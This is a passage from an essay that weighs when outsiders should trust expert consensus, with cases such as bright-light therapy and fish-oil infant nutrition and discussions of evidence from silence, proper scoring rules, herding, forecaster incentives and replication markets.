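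Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015. They partly returned in 2016, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights, but even then she suffered much less than before and had no suicidal thoughts. This is encouraging, but she is one person, and she knew what the lamps were for. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, and predicted only that it would work often enough to be worth trying for other people whose severe winter depression had resisted treatment.

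Trying the lamps made sense even for someone who doubted they would work. The couple had been considering spending months in South America every winter, so a 10% chance of avoiding that was probably worth $600. An outsider can reasonably do something no doctor recommends without believing that doctors are mistaken.

It also isn't clear that doctors were mistaken about anything here. Yudkowsky doesn't mention any who said that more light would be useless. He had searched the internet for studies of the idea and found none, so he had only their absence to interpret. One reader of *Inadequacy and Modesty* warned that anyone who claims to be the first to try something like brighter light boxes is quite likely wrong. The same reader thought it unsurprising that an unprofitable home remedy wouldn't reach a family doctor even if it worked.

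Researchers had been studying bright rooms for years. In *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*, an earlier randomized trial, 13 of 24 people who received the treatment improved by at least half, while none of the 24 in the comparison group did. But in such studies patients travelled to a clinic and spent at most two hours a day in the light. Nobody had lit a patient's home all day, or compared a bright room with an ordinary light box.

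Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022), in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, did both. They took the idea from *Inadequate Equilibria*, and Yudkowsky helped them raise money and contributed to the early design. They randomly assigned 62 patients to four weeks of one of two light treatments. Thirty put 40 to 70 very bright bulbs in a room at home and spent at least six hours a day there, at least five days a week. The other 32 sat close to a standard light box for half an hour each morning.

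Both groups improved considerably, and by similar amounts. The average patient began at about 27 points on a questionnaire, and scores fell by 11.6 points in the bright rooms and by 13.2 in front of the boxes. Seven patients in the first group and six in the second recovered enough to count as in remission. With so few patients, the difference between the treatments is very uncertain. The published averages and spreads are compatible with a bright room being anywhere from about 3 points better to about 6 points worse.

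The bulbs gave off far more light than a box, but less light reached patients' eyes because the bulbs hung much further away. According to Sandkühler and colleagues, the light reaching the eye averaged between about 1,400 and 1,800 lux (a measure of how strongly light falls on a surface), compared with 10,000 lux for someone sitting 20 centimetres from the box. Patients whose rooms were brighter than the median improved by 16.7 points, and those with dimmer rooms by 8.9. That fits the idea that more light works better, but nobody assigned brightness at random, so patients with bright and dim rooms may have differed in other ways.

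The trial also didn't test Yudkowsky's own prediction. He recommended the lamps for people whom light boxes hadn't helped, but the trial enrolled people with winter depression in general, many of whom a box would help. A trial that took only patients like Brienne might get a different result.

Sandkühler and colleagues suggest that nobody had done this before because so much light was prohibitively expensive until LEDs improved. If they are right, the opportunity was fairly new, so researchers need not have held a false belief or ignored a good opportunity for long. Yudkowsky was right that medicine's silence on his idea was weak evidence against it. We don't yet know whether the idea works better than the standard treatment.

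### Intravenous nutrition for infants

Some babies are born with digestive systems that don't work, and doctors keep them alive by pumping nutrients into a vein. In the United States, the standard source of fat was Intralipid, a soybean oil emulsion. Many babies fed intravenously developed liver disease, and some needed a transplant or died. A European product called Omegaven used fish oil instead.

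In his review, Alexander told the story much as Yudkowsky had. Doctors had known for decades that the American formula contained the wrong fats, and about a third of the babies who received it died. The right fats were cheap, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only the wrong ones. If this account were accurate, the experts would have believed the truth all along, and only the decision would have been bad.

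Alexander later corrected several details of this history in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*. It relies mainly on a speech by Kathleen Gura, the pharmacist who did most to get Omegaven approved, so it gives her side of the story. By this account, nobody in the early 2000s saw an interesting difference between the two products. Gura came across Omegaven in 2002 because Boston Children's Hospital had a patient who was allergic to soy. The FDA gave permission within 48 hours to import it. Colleagues at the hospital were studying the liver disease in animals. Gura persuaded them to try her leftover Omegaven, and it prevented the disease.

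Other specialists didn't believe it. Gura's team wrote almost 20 grant proposals, and she recalls always being told, "Everyone knows it's not the lipids." Their reason was that babies developed liver disease whether or not the mixture contained fats. But that shows only that something else can also cause the disease. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, even though people who have never smoked also get it.

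Infant nutrition is the best of the three cases for premise 2, because here the expert consensus was probably false and led to bad decisions. A funder who was sure that the fats had nothing to do with the disease had no reason to pay for research on them. But Gura's story doesn't show that a lack of reward for being right caused the specialists' mistake, and the people who corrected them were also specialists.

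In 2004 the team gave Omegaven to a newborn called Charlie, who was dying of liver disease and couldn't survive without intravenous feeding. He recovered, and so did other babies after him, but without a comparison group no one could tell how many would have recovered anyway. In 2006 the FDA itself paid for a small randomized trial, in which Omegaven cut deaths by a factor of four.

Stronger evidence was hard to get. The Boston doctors now thought it unethical to give any baby the older fluid for comparison. Researchers in Hong Kong began a randomized trial, but halfway through, the parents worked out what was happening and demanded Omegaven for their children. A review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, found only one weak study of whether the treatment worked. Alexander knows of no large trial since. UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, nevertheless suggests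 switching to Omegaven for infants with marked liver disease who will need intravenous feeding for at least another 30 days. It isn't settled whether soybean oil causes the disease or fish oil prevents it.

Omegaven stayed off the American market for a different reason. The FDA can't approve a drug until somebody applies, and Fresenius, the company that made Omegaven, didn't want to apply because the disease was rare, the product was cheap and the approval process was expensive. It could have made the same choice even if it had believed everything Gura said. Fresenius applied in 2012, after what Gura calls a "media war", and the FDA approved the drug in 2018. Until then, Boston Children's Hospital needed special permission to treat babies with it. Alexander estimates that hundreds to thousands of infants died preventably in the fourteen years after Charlie's recovery.

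Outsiders began discussing Omegaven only after the Boston team had been using it for years. According to Alexander's *contra drum on the fish oil story*, NBC reported on it in 2013, libertarian blogs took it up in 2014, and Yudkowsky's book came out in 2017. The outsiders were right to believe the Boston team over the doctors who had dismissed the treatment, but they hadn't noticed something that every expert had missed. They also tended to blame the FDA, which Gura remembers as one of her few allies, for a delay that began when a company decided not to apply.

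## Ownership: whether a question is somebody's job

The FDA could approve Omegaven only after somebody applied, and nobody had a duty to apply. Questions can also go unanswered because nobody has a duty to answer them. A question has an owner if identifiable people have the job of answering it and are accountable for the answer. We can check whether a question has an owner by asking who would have to explain themselves if it were still open a year from now. If we can say only "the doctors" or "the scientists", the question has no owner.

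Suppose villagers want to know whether an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. The county's bridge engineer owns the question if she has to post a weight limit and defend it to the council. She may still defend it badly, or choose an absurdly low limit to protect herself. Ownership means only that somebody has to examine the question and respond when the answer is challenged.

Researchers can study a topic without any of them being responsible for answering a particular question about it. University engineers may publish a thousand papers on ageing steel without inspecting a particular bridge. Researchers had studied light and winter depression for years, but none of them had the job of finding out what 130 bulbs in a patient's home would do.

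An institution can also have the power to decide without owning the question. The council can close the bridge or leave it open without ever learning how much weight the bridge can carry. The FDA had the final say on Omegaven, but that didn't oblige it to look for better sources of fat.

Finally, a profession may claim authority over a question that none of its members has to answer. If engineers insist that only engineers can judge bridges, the villagers know to ignore everyone else, but they still don't know which engineer to ask. The specialists who told Gura that everyone knew it wasn't the lipids were speaking for their field, but nothing in her account suggests that any of them had the job of checking.

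### Prices without an owner, and an owner without rivals

Nobody has the job of getting Microsoft's share price right. Analysts are responsible only for their own advice, and fund managers answer to their clients only for their own returns. Yet Yudkowsky says he can't beat this kind of price, so a question can get a good answer even when it is nobody's job to answer it.

Thousands of people earn a salary by studying shares, so the question arguably has many part-owners, and prices would be worse if nobody did the research. But no particular analyst matters much, because the market relies on free entry, and anyone who thinks a price is wrong can trade on that view. If everyone at one bank became lazy, traders elsewhere could profit from the bank's mistakes without its permission.

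At the Bank of Japan, by contrast, one committee had both the job of judging how much money the economy needed and the power to create it. Professional economists worked on the question full-time. But a critic who saw a mistake couldn't run a better policy alongside the old one. He had to persuade the committee or wait for a government to appoint a new governor.

This kept others from correcting the policy, but economists around the world could still say what they thought the bank should do, and many did. So the bank's exclusive position is a reason to give its own verdict less weight, but not a reason to discount economists outside it.

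Exclusive ownership also has a purpose. Countries make their central banks independent partly so that politicians can't create a boom just before an election. A rule that keeps out bad corrections will also keep out some good ones, and it would be hard to write a law that let in only the good ones.

Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* contrasts the bank with two questions open to everyone. He thinks the blogger who might be right about Japan would be far less plausible if he claimed that IBM shares were mispriced, or that it was easy to prove P≠NP (roughly, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solution they can quickly check). A trader who spots a wrong price can trade on it, and a mathematician who finds a short proof can publish it, both without waiting for a committee.

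Aaronson's own field, theoretical computer science, shows how free entry can work without a market. The field has many well-defined problems, and Aaronson says even a "total outsider" can get credit for solving one. Researchers don't need expensive equipment or ethics board approval, so the barriers to entry are very low. It may be nobody's job to settle a particular conjecture, but whoever settles it becomes known for it.

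This works best for problems that somebody has already stated. Aaronson asks why his field didn't invent Bitcoin or quantum computing, although it had laid some of the foundations for both. He wonders whether his colleagues overvalue mathematical fireworks relative to simple but revolutionary ideas. They founded a conference to encourage such ideas, but he thinks it came to look much like the rest of the field. One of his readers suggested a more innocent reason the field missed quantum computing, which is that it needed a kind of mathematics that physicists generally understand better.

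If the reader is right, the field did nothing wrong, but its experts still weren't the people to ask. An outsider in those years could have trusted theoretical computer scientists about almost any problem on their list, but she could have learned very little from the list about what they had left off it.

Free entry also does little good if nobody has a reason to enter. Any American could have traded on PredictIt's odd price for Hillary Clinton, but the price stayed odd because there was so little to gain. An owner helps most with questions like this, which outsiders gain little by answering. The county engineer inspects the bridge because it is her job, even if she can't make money or a reputation from it, and the villagers know whom to ask when she has said nothing. But if nobody else is allowed to inspect the bridge, her mistakes may go uncorrected for as long as she holds the job.

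### What silence is worth

An outsider with a new idea often finds that no expert has discussed it. She may then reason that if it were any good, she would have heard of it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

Not having heard of an event is sometimes excellent evidence that it didn't happen. Goldberg writes in the Illinois Times that if he hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. But he also describes a friend who confidently denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because the friend thought he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen that much, but the news had hardly covered it.

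Goldberg's word for what the friend lacked is *coverage*. Somebody must be in a position to find out whether the claim is true, and must reliably look into such things and report them. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions:

- a source exists that the person relies on for such matters
- the source reliably covers them
- enough time has passed for it to discover and report the fact
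- the person has heard no such report
- the person would have received the report if there had been one

When we hear nothing about a problem, we usually assume that we would have heard if there were one. This assumption can fail when coverage changes. Goldberg warns that many people still expect the local news to tell them what it used to, although the number of local outlets has fallen dramatically. If a town's newspaper closes, its readers will hear nothing more about conditions in the local prison, however bad they become.

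The likelihood ratio shows how much difference coverage makes. Suppose an outsider thinks it as likely as not that a cheap treatment works, and she has heard nothing about it. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that nobody would report success if the treatment didn't work. She might estimate the following chances for a treatment that does work:

| | Well-covered question | Barely covered question |
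|---|---|---|
| Somebody would have looked | 95% | 5% |
| They would have found that it works and said so | 95% | 95% |
| The report would have reached her | 95% | 95% |
| She would have heard by now | 86% | 4.5% |
| How strongly silence counts against it | 7 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| Probability that remains | 12% | 49% |

If *r* is the probability that she would have heard of a treatment if it worked, silence multiplies the odds that it works by 1 − *r*. On the well-covered question, silence lowers her probability from 50% to 12%. On the barely covered question, it makes almost no difference, even though the researchers are just as competent and honest.

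The assumption that nobody makes false reports is a little generous. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush before he died. If 5% of treatments that don't work produced a favourable report, silence on the well-covered question would count 6.7 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

Because she multiplies the three chances, one low chance makes silence very weak evidence. If somebody would certainly have looked and reported, but the report had only a 10% chance of reaching her, silence would count just 1.1 to 1. Goldberg's friend gave silence too much weight. Economists had measured the fall in poverty, but the news he followed had seldom mentioned it.

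In a passage quoted in *The Bayes Who Wasn't There*, Yudkowsky accepts the general rule that the absence of an observation can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce that observation. His example is gaps in the fossil record, which are weak evidence because fossils seldom form. Similarly, silence about a claim counts slightly against it if there was even a small chance we would have heard about it were it true.

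In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky applies the rule to his lamps. He imagines a modest critic who estimates that the treatment could help about 3% of Americans, or nine million people, for about $1,000 each. The critic says that if it worked, some company would already be selling it to such a large market. This is a reasonable argument from coverage, but it depends on a company having tested the idea and on enough time having passed since bright LEDs became affordable.

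One reader later told Yudkowsky that somebody had already tried much brighter light and written about it online. If so, a couple of hours of searching had missed the report. Finding nothing was therefore even weaker evidence than Yudkowsky thought, because he had questioned whether anyone had investigated the idea but not whether he would have found out if they had.

Silence about a question is more informative when someone owns the question, because the owner is likely to have looked into it and, since she must answer for it, is more likely to say what she found. But a question without an owner can still be well covered. If there were an easy proof that P≠NP, someone would probably have published it by now, because many people would love to be famous for it. And if an owner keeps her findings secret, other people may not be able to tell what her silence means.

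### Silence and rejection

Someone who hears only that "no doctor recommends" a treatment can't tell whether doctors have never considered it or have tested it and found it useless.

She can use coverage to guess whether anyone has looked. Suppose that researchers who study a treatment and find no benefit publish nothing. Given the figures in the table and the fact that she has heard nothing, there is about a 91% chance that somebody looked into the well-covered treatment and about a 3% chance that somebody looked into the barely covered one. Silence on a well-covered question usually means that people have looked and found nothing worth reporting, so she can treat it much like a rejection.

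Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, applies this idea to objections. He is replying to Hrishikesh Joshi, who argued in 2025 that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts publicly answer objections, including bad ones, because a layperson can't tell which are bad. Levy answers that someone who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good answer from a bad one either, so watching experts answer wouldn't help her. This seems too strong if Goldman is right that a layperson can learn something from which expert leaves points unanswered. But Levy's main point doesn't depend on that claim. He thinks she can dismiss an objection that experts have ignored if she has good reason to believe that they would have addressed it if it had been worth addressing, that they would have changed their minds if it had been good enough, and that she would have heard if they had.

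Levy limits this to the broad outlines of subjects that matter to the public. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause 2.5 to 4 degrees of warming. If a video claims the true range is 2.45 to 3.98, a viewer can't dismiss it just because she hasn't heard it elsewhere, since the media wouldn't report such a small revision. She also might not hear if archaeologists changed their minds about when a volcano erupted in the Bronze Age.

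Levy infers the first two beliefs from the reliability of the experts. He argues that if we are justified in trusting them at all, we must be justified in thinking that they notice and respond to good objections. That may be true of objections to their conclusions, but it doesn't extend to every idea near their subject. A psychiatrist can be reliable about light boxes and never have wondered what would happen if a patient filled her house with bulbs. When a question is nobody's job and few people have a reason to study it, good experts may leave a good idea unexamined for years.

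Levy also accepts that the reasoning can feel the same whether it is used well or badly. Someone who ignores good objections to bad science may be just as sure that the experts would have spoken up if the objections were good as someone who ignores bad objections to good science, but she doesn't have the support she thinks she has. This is a problem for anyone trying to settle a dispute about whether the experts are reliable, because an appeal to their silence assumes that they are.

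An outsider can therefore discount experts' silence when she has good reason to think the question is poorly covered, without accusing anyone of incompetence or bad motives. She doesn't really need Yudkowsky's argument against consensus either, because there is no consensus on a claim nobody has examined. Even Lewis makes an exception for questions that hardly anyone has studied.

She gains only a little by ignoring an uninformative silence, because she is left with the odds she had before, and for most new treatments those odds are poor. If experts haven't answered her because none of them has read her argument, their failure to refute it isn't evidence for it either.

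Rejection is harder to discount, but she should check that the experts examined the claim, can state it accurately, and can say what they looked at. The specialists who turned down Gura's grant proposals gave a reason that didn't bear on her claim. When experts dismiss an idea without looking into it, their rejection is little more informative than their earlier silence.

If the experts did look carefully and still said no, it no longer matters much whether answering the question was anybody's job, because someone did the work anyway. To reject their verdict, the outsider needs a reason to think they did the work badly or misreported what they found.

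## Incentives: what people are rewarded for

An expert who has looked into a question can still mislead people about it if she would be rewarded more for a false answer. She can also stop looking too early because nobody rewards her for continuing. People blame bad incentives for both problems, but an outsider should treat her answer differently in each case.

Suppose a geologist has to estimate how likely the slope above a village is to slide this winter. She has an accuracy incentive if the village pays her a bonus in spring based on how close her estimate came to what happened. But a newspaper that quotes whoever rings back first rewards speed, a journal that prefers striking results rewards finding them, and a panel that reappoints members who fit in rewards agreement. If the council would blame her for a slide she hadn't predicted but forgive a false alarm, it is in her interest to warn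 them whatever she thinks. Alexander's central banker, who kept money tight to stay respectable, had a similar incentive.

A geologist on a fixed salary may face none of these pressures. She earns nothing extra by drilling another borehole or by changing her figure. The strong version of premise 2 implies that her opinion is worth as little as that of a colleague whose job depends on saying "safe", which can't be right if she has already drilled enough boreholes.

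### Paying for an honest probability

If the village pays the bonus only for a correct yes or no, she will say "no slide" whenever she thinks the risk is below half, and the villagers won't learn whether she put the risk at 2% or 45%.

Asking for a probability doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the village fines her in proportion to the gap between her figure and the outcome, counting a slide as 1 and no slide as 0. If she thinks the risk is 30%, an honest report gives an expected gap of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she reports zero, the expected gap is only 0.3, so the fine encourages her to tell the village that it is perfectly safe.

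In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the gap, and forecasters still use his measure, now called the Brier score. A lower score is better. Let *p* be the geologist's real probability and *f* the one she reports. With probability *p* the slope slides and her penalty is (1 − *f*)². Otherwise it is *f*². Her expected penalty is therefore

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

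Her report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term before it is zero only if *f* = *p*, so reporting honestly is best whatever she believes. If her real probability is 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 30%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says zero. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe.

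Under a proper rule, her best choice is to report honestly even if the stakes are tiny, but it takes larger stakes to get her to do research. Suppose a new survey of the slope would leave her at either 80% or 5%. Since she is at 30% now, she must think the higher figure has a one-in-three chance. Her expected penalty after the survey would be about 0.085, which is 0.125 lower than it is now. If the village charges £1,000 for each point of penalty, the survey saves her £125 on average, and she won't do it if it takes £500 worth of her time. At £10,000 a point, it saves her £1,250 on average, so she will do it.

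The rule also assumes that nothing else she cares about depends on her report. Suppose her colleagues all say 10%, and she gives equal weight to the squared gap between her report and theirs and the squared gap between her report and the outcome. Her best report is then 20%, halfway between her opinion and theirs. If she cares only about matching them, her best report is the average she expects from them, and her own boreholes matter only if they help her predict it.

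### Fitting in

People can copy one another even when nobody openly rewards agreement. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with useful private information, or dumb, with information that is only noise, and neither knows which he is. They care about how able future employers will think they are, not about profit. If smart managers tend to receive the same information, two managers who disagree both look less smart, so the second has a reason to imitate the first and ignore useful information of his own.

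In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers can herd even if smart ones don't tend to get the same information. Suppose everyone initially gives a project a 60% chance of success, and each manager's private information is right 70% of the time. One manager gets good news and invests, which raises the probability to about 78%. The next gets bad news, which brings it back to 60%. Since the project is still more likely to succeed than fail, his bad news is probably wrong. Refusing to invest would reveal that he got it, so he has a reason to invest and appear to have had good news.

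A manager who copies another's investment may lose his investors money. If success earns £1 million and failure loses £2 million, an investment with a 60% chance of success has an expected loss of £200,000. Outsiders also learn nothing about his private information from his decision, because he would have invested whether that information was good or bad. The same is true of every manager who follows him, so a hundred investments may reflect only one manager's private information.

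People can herd even when they are rewarded only for being right. Suppose the second man were investing his own money and stood to gain as much as he could lose. With a 60% chance of success, he should invest despite his bad news, and so should everyone after him. Economists call this statistical herding. Each of them decides sensibly given what he knows, but his decision doesn't reveal his private information, so the crowd's agreement is hardly better evidence than the first man's decision. Rewarding every member of a group for accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that their consensus has a high likelihood ratio.

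Yudkowsky's favourite example of accuracy, the stock market, has a related weakness. A trader who has to sell soon makes money by predicting what others will pay, which may differ from what the company is worth. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein show in *Herd on the Street* that such traders may all study the same information because other informed traders are studying it, even if it has nothing to do with the company's prospects. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how common the behaviour is. But being unable to predict next month's price is a better reason not to trade than to believe that the current price is the company's true value.

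### Forecasters who want to look good

Clients can compare economic forecasters' figures with what happened and hire the ones who did well. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) argues that this comparison gives forecasters a reason to misreport, even though it seems to give them a strong incentive to be accurate.

Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 2%, a forecaster's private data point to 4%, and she considers the two equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%. But clients who assume she is being honest can work out that her data pointed to 4%. If growth comes in near 3%, as she expects, her data will look about a point too high. She would seem better informed if clients thought her data had pointed to 3%, so she announces 2.5%, the honest forecast for someone whose data pointed to 3%.

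Clients who understand this will stop taking her figures at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that she then can't convey everything she knows, but can still tell clients whether her data were above or below the public expectation. Suppose the public expectation and her data are each typically off by one percentage point. Clients should then expect growth of about 2.6% when she says "above" and 1.4% when she says "below". Their average squared error is about 0.68, compared with 0.5 if she were honest and 1 if they never heard from her, so they still get nearly two-thirds of the benefit of her data.

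An experiment gives some support to the theory. According to Newswise, people who played the forecaster misreported their information 51% of the time when the outcome was fairly uncertain and 63% of the time when it was less uncertain. The theory predicts this increase because people have more to gain by moving towards a shared expectation when it is strong.

A prize for the most accurate forecaster encourages exaggeration. The *Wall Street Journal* ran such a contest every half-year and usually published an article about the winner. If the public expectation is 2%, most contestants forecast close to it, so one who is right at 2.1% shares the credit with many others. A forecaster who moves slightly further from 2% than her honest forecast barely reduces her chance of being right, and she shares the credit with fewer people if she is. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a large winner-takes-all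 contest, a forecaster whose data point to 4% announces about 3.24% instead of her honest forecast of 3%.

Readers who know how the contest works can undo this exaggeration, because all the contestants exaggerate by the same rule. Someone who sees a forecast of 3.24% can work out that the contestant's data showed 4% and that an honest forecast would have been 3%. Herding does more lasting damage because people with different private information make the same public statement, so readers can't recover that information.

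Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two motives. Forecasters who care mainly about their reputation stay too close to the public expectation, and those who care mainly about winning move too far from it. Forecasters report honestly only if the two motives cancel out. The direction of the bias can also change over a career. Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, because good forecasters' views usually differ more from the consensus. They cite a finding that older forecasters deviate from the consensus more.

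One remedy is for clients to commit in advance to judging a forecaster by the size of her error, without trying to guess what data lay behind her figure. She then does best by announcing 3%. Some surveys of professional forecasters instead withhold respondents' names, so that economists can say what they believe without worrying about how a mistake would look. Anonymity also means they get no credit for being right, but the organizers think their answers will be better anyway because they no longer have reasons to shade them.

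### Credit for being first

Scientists compete for recognition more than for money, and recognition goes mainly to whoever makes a discovery first. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Newton fought Leibniz over who had invented calculus, and many lesser scientists have had similar quarrels. Merton attributed these quarrels to science as an institution rather than to vanity. Science prizes originality, he thought, and recognition for an original contribution is the main thing a scientist can own.

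A team that finishes a week after its rival gets almost nothing for years of equally good work. This may seem unfair, but Michael Strevens defends the practice in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argues that society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so rewarding only the first roughly matches what each team contributes. The practice also affects which projects scientists choose.

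Suppose, for example, that two equally fast laboratories must each choose between two methods, exactly one of which will lead to a cure. The better-looking method has a 60% chance of being the right one. If every laboratory that found the cure got full credit, both would choose that method, leaving a 40% chance of no cure. Under the priority rule, only the first to find the cure gets credit, so two laboratories using the better-looking method would each have a 30% chance of getting it. One of them does better to switch to the other method, where it has a 40% chance and no rival. With the laboratories using different methods, one of them will find the cure.

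Credit tracks truth only if researchers also lose it for false claims. Suppose a researcher gains one unit of credit by publishing a claim and loses five if others show that it is false. If others catch 80% of false claims, she can expect to gain by publishing only if she thinks the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. If they catch 5%, her expected loss is at most a quarter of a unit, so she can expect to gain even by publishing a claim she is sure is false. Most scientists wouldn't publish such a claim, but many might publish one they half believe.

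In mathematics, others can check a proof line by line, and a famous claim attracts many people who would enjoy finding an error in it. A psychologist who wants to check a published experiment may have to run it again with hundreds of new participants. If the result holds up, she gets little credit, because the priority rule rewards whoever published it first. The rule therefore discourages replication, one of the checks on published findings. An outsider who wants to know whether scientific credit makes a field reliable should ask how often its researchers repeat one another's work, and what happens to those whose results don't hold up.

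### Whether payment makes people more accurate

Premise 2 depends on the assumption that people are much less accurate without a reward for accuracy. Economists and psychologists have tested this many times by paying some participants for good answers and paying others less or nothing.

In *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 such studies. The most common result was no change in average performance, though payment often made people's answers less scattered. Payment helped most on tasks where effort improves the result. In one study, people who earned ten cents for each item they recalled from a list remembered an average of 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for people paid a flat fee. In another, people remembered 55% of the words worth five cents and 18% of those worth one cent, and their pupils widened slightly more for the five-cent words.

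Extra effort doesn't help people who lack the skill for a task. Payment didn't improve bids in a puzzle about buying a company, for example, because working out the best bid is very hard. Payment can even make people less accurate. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, students had to predict from grades which of 20 others had won honours. They had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, and the experimenters warned them that it was difficult to beat. Unpaid students mostly used it and got 66% right, while paid students trusted their own judgment more often and got 63%.

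Camerer and Hogarth also summarize a study by Robert Ashton that compared money with other ways of improving judgment. Participants predicted companies' bond ratings from three financial figures. Some could win a prize of about $120, which went to the best two of 51.

| Conditions | Average number of correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No help and no prize | 4.64 |
| Had to justify their answers in writing | 5.31 |
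| Received feedback | 5.55 |
| Could win a prize | 5.58 |
| Had a scoring formula and could win a prize | 6.04 |
| Had a scoring formula and no prize | 6.38 |

Feedback helped about as much as the prize, and having to explain an answer helped nearly as much. The formula helped most, though people who had it did slightly worse when a prize was offered. This is a single study with small groups, so the exact order of these effects may not be reliable, but the results are evidence against the view that only money produces accuracy.

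Camerer and Hogarth state the limits of their review. They included studies they already knew of, along with those from four leading economics journals, so the sample isn't random. Many of the participants were volunteers who may have enjoyed the tasks. Studies with few participants can also miss a real effect. Most importantly, an experiment lasts an hour or two, so it shows how payment affects people with the skills they already have. A profession that pays well for accuracy may attract abler people and give them a reason to spend ten years learning. We can't learn from these experiments how much that matters, and it may matter more than effort during a task.

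A comparison of two betting markets comes closer to real forecasting. In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared forecasts of 208 American football games on TradeSports, where people bet their own money, and NewsFutures, where they bet play money. The play-money market predicted the games as well as the real-money one. On both, the favourites won about two-thirds of the time, and prices roughly matched how often teams won. Both markets also did better than nearly all of the roughly 2,000 people in an online forecasting contest.

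Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money may give people more reason to look for information. But anyone with a large bank account can bet heavily in a real-money market, while in a play-money market only people who have predicted well have much to bet. The NewsFutures players had some rewards too, since they could use their winnings to bid for prizes and see their names on a ranking. Football fans enjoy predicting football and get a result every week. We shouldn't expect people to work as hard without pay on a dull question that stays open for thirty years.

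### What researchers know and journals don't show

Journals prefer positive results, so they may be a poor guide to what scientists believe. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) used a market to measure those beliefs. Other teams were repeating experiments from leading psychology journals. Before the results came in, Dreber and colleagues gave psychologists money to trade contracts that paid out if a particular experiment replicated, meaning that the new team found the same effect.

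Of the 41 replications that teams finished in time, 16 succeeded. The journals had presented all 41 original findings as positive results, so a reader couldn't tell from publication alone which would replicate. The traders could partly tell, and were right about 71% of the experiments if we count a price above 50 cents on the dollar as a prediction of success. They were also too optimistic, since the average price implied that 55% would replicate and only 39% did.

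The psychologists had also answered a survey before trading, with no payment for accuracy, and the survey was right 58% of the time. The gap between the market and the survey looks like evidence for paying people, but it was smaller once later projects were included. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled this study with three similar ones, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets were right on 73% of the findings and the surveys on roughly two-thirds. The average survey answers tracked the results almost as closely as the market prices did, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation).

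Even a larger gap between the market and the survey wouldn't have isolated the effect of money, because only traders could see the price and learn from one another. Survey respondents also knew they were about to trade, so some may have prepared. Still, researchers with nothing to gain from a correct survey answer did not do much worse than the market.

This is a problem for the strong version of premise 2. Psychology in those years rewarded publication much more than being right, and many published findings were false or exaggerated. An outsider had good reason to distrust the journals, but she would have been wrong to conclude that psychologists knew no more than she did about which findings would last. She could have learned a good deal by asking several of them, in private, which results they would bet on.

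### What a distorted answer is still worth

Sometimes an outsider can't ask experts in private and has only what they say in public, where they have a reason to give a particular answer. Their public answer may still be useful, especially if it goes against that incentive.

Suppose a company pays experts to assess its products. They say "safe" for 90% of safe products, but also for 80% of unsafe ones. The word "safe" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who thought a product was as likely to be safe as not should raise her probability that it is safe from 50% to about 53%, which is hardly enough to justify asking them. But the same experts say "unsafe" for 20% of unsafe products and only 10% of safe ones. The word "unsafe" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise her probability that the product is unsafe from 50% to 67%.

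She can go wrong by just counting votes. Suppose ten of these experts judge a product independently, and eight say "safe". Their eight votes together count 1.125⁸, or about 2.6 to 1, in favour of safety. The two who say "unsafe" count 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 against it. Together, the ten votes are evidence of danger, by about 1.6 to 1, even though most of them were for "safe". If all ten had said "safe", their votes would have counted about 3.2 to 1 in favour of safety, which is still weaker evidence than the judgment of one honest expert who is right 80% of the time.

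Pressure to say "safe" doesn't necessarily make a warning weaker evidence. Suppose experts would be right 80% of the time without pressure, so that "safe" and "unsafe" both had a ratio of 4. Now suppose the company persuades half of those who would have said "unsafe" to say "safe" instead, whether or not the product is dangerous. Experts now say "safe" about 90% of safe products and 60% of unsafe ones, so the ratio for "safe" falls to 1.5. They say "unsafe" about 40% of unsafe products and 10% of safe ones, so warnings are half as common but their ratio is still 4. If experts with strong evidence are harder to persuade, the remaining warnings are stronger evidence than before.

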